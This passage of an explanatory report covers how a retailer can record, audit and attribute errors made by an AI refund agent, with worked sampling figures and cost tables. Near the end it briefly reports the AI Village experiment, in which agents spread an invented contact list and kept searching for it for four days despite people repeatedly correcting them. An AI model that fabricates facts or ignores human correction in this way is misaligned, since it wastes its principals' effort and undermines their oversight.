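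| Agent version and logged action | Agent and version numbers | A-02, version 15 |
| Risk and control | Risk number | R-11 |
| Control and logged action | Control number | C-07 |
| Logged action and oversight decision | Action number | 884213 |
| Logged action and outcome | Action number | 884213 |
| Outcome and incident | Incident number | I-31 |
| Incident and risk | Risk number | R-11 |

Tables can also connect through other tables. An owner has no direct link to an overpayment, but an analyst can trace the payment to the action, the action to the agent, and the agent to the person who was responsible on that date.

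The record keeps owners in a separate table, with dates, because managers change jobs. If the retailer typed the new name over the old one, nobody could tell later who was responsible when a refund went wrong. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), nearly all the practitioners agreed that companies need an inventory of agents and their owners before they can explain what the agents do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that companies link each agent's identity to a named owner and don't let agents use shared credentials. If the agent logged in to the payment system with a clerk's password, its refunds would look like the clerk's. This problem seems common. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, cite a survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish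 what their agents did from what people did.

Each risk also belongs to a broader company-wide risk. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) explains the value of combining risk measures from individual systems in this way. The retailer can add the agent's overpayments to its clerks' overpayments, since both are in pounds. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping the list of risks short by including only those that research or real cases support. The retailer's own audit findings should count as real cases.

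The retailer also has to decide what counts as an override. A reviewer may correct the refund amount or only reword the message to the customer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for work that people and agents share, has a field for whether the reviewer kept the agent's decision. If rewording counted as an override, a month with 20 rejected refunds and 300 reworded messages would have an override rate of 16% instead of 1%. In this example, only a rejection or a change to the amount counts.

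Agreeing on a single identifier can be hard. The European Commission rejected the supervisors' draft rules for the supplier registers because it wanted to let firms choose between two kinds of company code, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Implementing Regulation on Standard Templates for the Register of Information*. The final rules accept either code, so anyone who combines the registers may need a list that matches one kind to the other. The retailer has a similar problem because its bank numbers payments in its own way. The outcome table therefore stores the bank's payment number next to the action number. Staff also compare the payments with the bank's statement, because linked data can still be wrong, as banks found after 2008.

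### One month of refunds, errors and savings

In March, reviewers rejected 20 of the 2,000 large refunds and were right every time. The override rate was therefore 1%, and a director might conclude that the agent gets 99% of large refunds right.

Internal audit then took a random sample of 200 of the 1,980 refunds that reviewers had approved. The auditors worked out from the order and the returns policy what each customer was due, and only then looked at what the agent had paid, because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. Ten of the 200 refunds were wrong. If that is typical, 5% of the approved refunds, or about 99, were wrong. The reviewers' share of the errors caught was:

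20 ÷ (20 + 99) = 17%

Because the sample is small, the number of wrong approvals could plausibly range from 54 to 177 (95% confidence interval), which means reviewers caught between about 10% and 27% of the errors.

Nobody had looked at the other 38,000 refunds. The auditors checked a random 400 of them and found four wrong, which implies about 380 wrong in all. The retailer still reviews a far larger share of its agent's work than Anthropic does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates that people at Anthropic look at 0.0001% of agent activity or less.

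The retailer could save time by checking only the refunds an AI flags as suspicious, but it would probably miss some kinds of error completely. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this approach for American food benefits. When the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions down to their target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27.

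The average error was £150 for large refunds and £30 for small ones. All were overpayments that the retailer did not recover.

| Refunds paid | Number | In the audit sample | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and approved | 1,980 | 200 | 10 | 99 | £14,850 |
| Not reviewed | 38,000 | 400 | 4 | 380 | £11,400 |
| Total | 39,980 | 600 | 14 | 479 | £26,250 |

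The retailer can then calculate the net business impact, in the same way as for the payments company's agent:

| Item | March |
|---|---|
| Handling savings | £80,000 |
| Errors | −£26,250 |
| Running the agent | −£12,000 |
| Reviewers | −£2,500 |
| **Net business impact** | **£39,250** |

If the agent had paid some customers too little, their losses would appear on a separate line.

The result is less precise than it looks. Four errors in a sample of 400 are compatible with anything from about 150 to 970 wrong refunds. If both error counts were at the top of their ranges, errors would cost about £55,600 and the retailer would still be roughly £10,000 better off. But the averages of £150 and £30 come from only 14 refunds, so one very large overpayment could change them a lot. The £80,000 is also an estimate, because it depends on what the retailer would have spent without the agent. The table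 leaves out the auditors' time, which would reduce the result by £3,000 if each of the 600 checks cost £5.

### Whether the reviews are worth paying for

Each review costs £1.25 on average. If the 20 rejected refunds were also each £150 too high, rejecting them saved £3,000, which is £500 more than the reviews cost. Reviewing the other 38,000 refunds at the same price would cost £47,500 and prevent at most £11,400 of losses, so the retailer shouldn't review them.

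Improving the existing reviews makes more sense. If reviewers took twice as long and caught half of the 119 errors, the reviews would cost £5,000 and save nearly £9,000.

Some evidence suggests that more checking helps, at least when the reviewer is an AI. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in short financial briefs with nine figures each and limited how many figures an AI reviewer could look up. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These results aren't evidence about people, who get tired and distracted in ways that an AI doesn't.

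The retailer could test its reviewers by planting wrong refunds, as in the test of combined assurance. Reid and colleagues also suggest taking real past cases, establishing the right answers without time pressure, and comparing these with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. If the reviewers do much better with more time, the retailer should reduce their workload before blaming them. It should also mark the planted refunds in the outcome table, or finance will count them as real losses.

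### Three reports from the same data

Helen Marsh, the retailer's head of customer service, is the agent's accountable owner. Her report is about what to fix:

> Reviewers rejected 20 of 2,000 large refunds in March but approved about 99 others that they should have rejected. Nine of the 10 wrong approvals that auditors found were for orders with several items, and reviewers typically spent six seconds on them. The review screen doesn't show the price of each returned item. Please have the prices added by 15 April. The 14 wrong refunds are on the attached list.

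The risk committee has to decide whether the retailer can accept the losses:

> The refund agent's errors cost about £26,250 in March, above the board's limit of £20,000 a month. The true cost could be between £12,600 and £55,600. After all costs, the agent still saved about £39,250. Reviewers, the main control on large refunds, caught about 17% of the errors. The risk department has raised its rating from medium to high. The committee needs to decide whether to accept the losses until the new review screen is ready or require a full recalculation of every large refund on an order with several items.

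The audit committee needs to know how far it can trust these figures:

> Internal audit checked a random sample of 600 of the 39,980 refunds paid in March and found 14 wrong. Every large refund had the required approval, but the approvals did not prevent most errors. We matched 598 of the 600 payments to the bank's statement. The other two had no payment number. The estimate of error costs is reasonable. We have not tested the £80,000 of savings that management reports.

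The readers get different reports because they have different decisions to make. Marsh can change the review screen but can't raise the board's limit. The audit committee needs to know that nobody has tested the largest number in the calculation, but it doesn't need to know about the screen.

None of the reports cites the override rate as evidence that the agent works well, because careless reviewers can also produce a low rate. Koch and Wellbrock warn against blaming reviewers who lack the time or information to do their job and are therefore "formally responsible but practically powerless". A reviewer who has six seconds and can't see the price of each item may be able to do little except press "approve".

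### From the board's figure to one refund

Suppose a director asks where the £26,250 comes from. An analyst can answer in six steps:

1. The figure consists of £14,850 for large refunds and £11,400 for small ones.
2. The £14,850 comes from the 10 wrong refunds in the sample of 200. Each of them represents 9.9 refunds, because 1,980 ÷ 200 = 9.9.
3. One of the 10 is payment 5501932. The customer had returned a £160 desk, but the agent also refunded the £150 chair from the same order, and so paid £310.
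4. The payment leads to action 884213, which version 15 of the agent carried out on 21 March.
5. The action leads to control C-07, which requires a person's approval above £200, and to the decision of a reviewer who approved the refund after six seconds. The control leads to risk R-11, overpayment on orders with several items.
6. The agent's number leads to Helen Marsh, who was its owner on that date.

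The retailer should save these rows with the board's report, because later corrections could change them. Sure calls such a collection an "audit bundle" and would include the relevant policies, logs and approvals, notes on how staff corrected the problem, and a statement from the business owner.

The trail leads to a real refund, but most of the £26,250 is an estimate. The audit identified only 14 of about 479 wrong refunds, so the retailer doesn't know which other customers it overpaid.

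The sample also gives some refunds a large effect on the board's figure. The £150 overpayment for the chair adds £1,485. Each £30 error in the other sample adds £2,850 because it represents 95 refunds. If the auditors find five such errors in April instead of four, the reported cost will rise by that amount even if the agent hasn't changed. A director who wants to see a trend should look at several months together.

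### What departments share and what they keep separate

Departments should share identifiers, facts and definitions, including what counts as a wrong refund. The retailer counts a refund as wrong if it differs by more than £1 from what the returns policy allows, whether or not the customer complains. Judgements should stay with the people who have to defend them, and only people who need private information should have access to it.

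| Subject | In the shared record | Kept separately | Who controls the separate part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Risk number, description and measured losses | The rating and the reasons for it | Risk department |
| Audit | Selection method and the correct amount for each audited refund | The audit opinion and working papers | Internal audit |
| Law | What happened, who knew and what they did | Advice on the company's liability | Lawyers |
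| Customers | Reference number, order number and amounts | Names, addresses, photographs and conversations | A few authorised staff in customer service |

The risk committee sees the separate risk rating next to the losses, but Marsh can't lower the rating. A separate rating can become outdated. The retailer can reduce this danger by dating each rating and alerting the risk department whenever losses pass a threshold.

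Auditors should enter their findings only after they have finished the sample. If reviewers could see which refunds the auditors were checking, they might take more care over those and make the control look better than it is. The audit opinion stays separate to protect the auditors' independence.

The customer's reference number still needs protection. The retailer can use it to look up the customer's name, so data protection law still applies.

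*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar division for a register of agents outside the company. The register would contain basic facts, such as an agent's function, permissions and responsible party, while only the relevant parties could see the full chain of events. The paper also criticises the EU's register of high-risk AI systems for not linking a system's entry to what the system does in operation. In the retailer's record, the agent and version numbers on each action provide that link.

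### An agent that changes in the middle of the month

Version 15 replaced version 14 on 16 March, when the supplier introduced a new model. Of the 200 approved refunds in the audit sample, 100 came from each version.

| | Version 14 | Version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved refunds in the sample | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Error rate | 2% | 8% |

The monthly average of 5% describes neither version well. The new version looks four times as bad, but the samples are too small to be sure. If both versions were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten.

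The retailer can get a clearer answer by running 300 old orders through both versions with a test payment tool. If version 14 got 6 wrong and version 15 got 30 wrong, the new version would almost certainly be worse. The retailer could then go back to version 14, if the supplier still offered it.

Some cases will start under one version and finish under the other, so the log has to store the version for every action. Late information also has to be recorded under the month of the action it concerns. If a customer reports in April that a March refund was wrong, the retailer should correct the March figures and attribute the error to the version that issued the refund.

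Changes outside the agent can matter as much as a new model. IMDA lists changes in the business and in regulation among the reasons for a new review. If the retailer extended its returns period from 30 to 60 days, an unchanged agent that still applied the old rule would start refusing valid refunds. The version table therefore includes the returns policy.

The design can handle a mid-month change as long as somebody records it. If the supplier replaced the model without telling anyone, every refund in March might appear under version 14, and the retailer could wrongly conclude that the old version had suddenly got worse.

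### A supplier's agent without a log

Suppose the retailer also rents an agent that decides warranty claims, and the supplier won't share its log. The retailer still has its own records of orders, payments and complaints, so it can check a random sample of claims as before and estimate what the errors cost. It can therefore still report a figure for net business impact, but it can't tell what the agent read, which version made a decision or why that decision was wrong.

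In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing log information affects the diagnosis of failures. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked which part of the system was responsible for each failure and at which step. They then tested whether an AI tool could identify the same part and step from different versions of the logs.

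| What the tool could see | Named the right part | Found the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| The complete log | 66% | 30% |
| The log without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| The log without inputs or information about the system's design | 54% | 17% |

The retailer would do even worse because it would see only the final decision on each claim. It should write "not available" in the missing fields rather than leave them empty.

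The retailer can also place its own software between the agent and the bank. This software would record each payment request, check the limit and send the money. The retailer would then have a reliable log of every payment, though not of the reasoning behind it. The pharmaceutical company MSD goes further and, by default, confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's own systems, according to a case study from IMDA. Under such a rule, the warranty agent could only recommend payments, and the retailer would give up part of the savings.

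So the record can show what this agent costs, but not how to fix it. That may be acceptable for small warranty claims, where the retailer can limit the payments or change suppliers. A lender that must tell applicants why it rejected them shouldn't use an agent without a log.

### One refund and four agents

Suppose the retailer divides the refund work among four agents. One reads the customer's message, a second calculates the amount, a third checks it and the fourth pays it. Tracing links their actions under the same case number. If several copies of an agent work at once, each copy needs its own number, as Reid and colleagues advise.

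An investigator can now see every step of the £310 refund, but it is still not obvious which agent was at fault. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, look for the earliest step where a correction would have let the task succeed, which here would be the calculation. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the mistake could still be corrected until that agent failed to catch it. Both definitions are reasonable. The retailer should record both causes, because switching between the definitions could move errors from one team's figures to another's.

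Software can suggest where to look, but it isn't accurate enough to fill in the causes by itself. Liao and colleagues compared their method with 10 others on two sets of failed runs. The best results were:

| | Runs that people had designed | Runs from automatically assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right agent | 74% | 69% |
| Found the exact step | 33% | 50% |

An invented fact can also spread from agent to agent. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment called AI Village, in which one agent made up a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. An invented order detail could spread through the refund agents in the same way. The log should therefore give the source of each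 amount, so that an investigator can see whether it came from the order system or from another agent.

Sometimes no single agent is at fault. In an example from IMDA, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while an agent that protects revenue blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each follows its instructions, but one promises the customer a refund and the other refuses it. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that comes from many individually reasonable actions, and recommend deciding in advance who will be accountable.

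The eight tables don't yet allow for that, because each owner answers for one agent. The retailer has to add a process number to the owner and action tables and appoint one person to answer for refunds as a whole. The £150 loss and the savings also belong to the case rather than to any one agent. If four teams each claimed the full £80,000, the retailer would report savings of £320,000.

### When a spreadsheet is enough

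A furniture shop doesn't need eight linked tables if its agent drafts 200 refunds a month and the owner pays each one. If 1% of the refunds were wrong by £30 each, the shop would lose £60 a month, which is probably less than a database would cost to maintain.

One sheet could describe the agent and another could list the refunds. Koch and Wellbrock propose a one-page "agent charter" that would do for the first sheet. It covers the agent's purpose, users and data, what it may and may not do, who owns it, how to judge its success and how to shut it down. Their framework is a proposal that they haven't tested in companies, but a single page costs little to try. The sheet of refunds needs these columns:

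- order number and date
- agent version
- amount the agent proposed
- amount paid
- amount due, for refunds that the owner rechecks
- reason for any difference

The order number can be the only identifier, because one person can look up everything else. The owner could recheck every refund above £100 and 20 smaller ones a month. This would reveal a serious fault quickly, but it could take many months to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one. The owner should also save a locked copy of the spreadsheet each month, because anyone with access to the original can change it without leaving a trace.

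The shop will need linked tables when it can no longer match payments to cases by hand. This is likely to happen if the agent starts paying customers without approval, if several agents work on the same refund, or if several departments edit the file. The number of employees matters much less. A firm of ten people whose agent makes 5,000 payments a month needs linked tables, while a large company with one agent that only drafts letters can probably manage with a spreadsheet.
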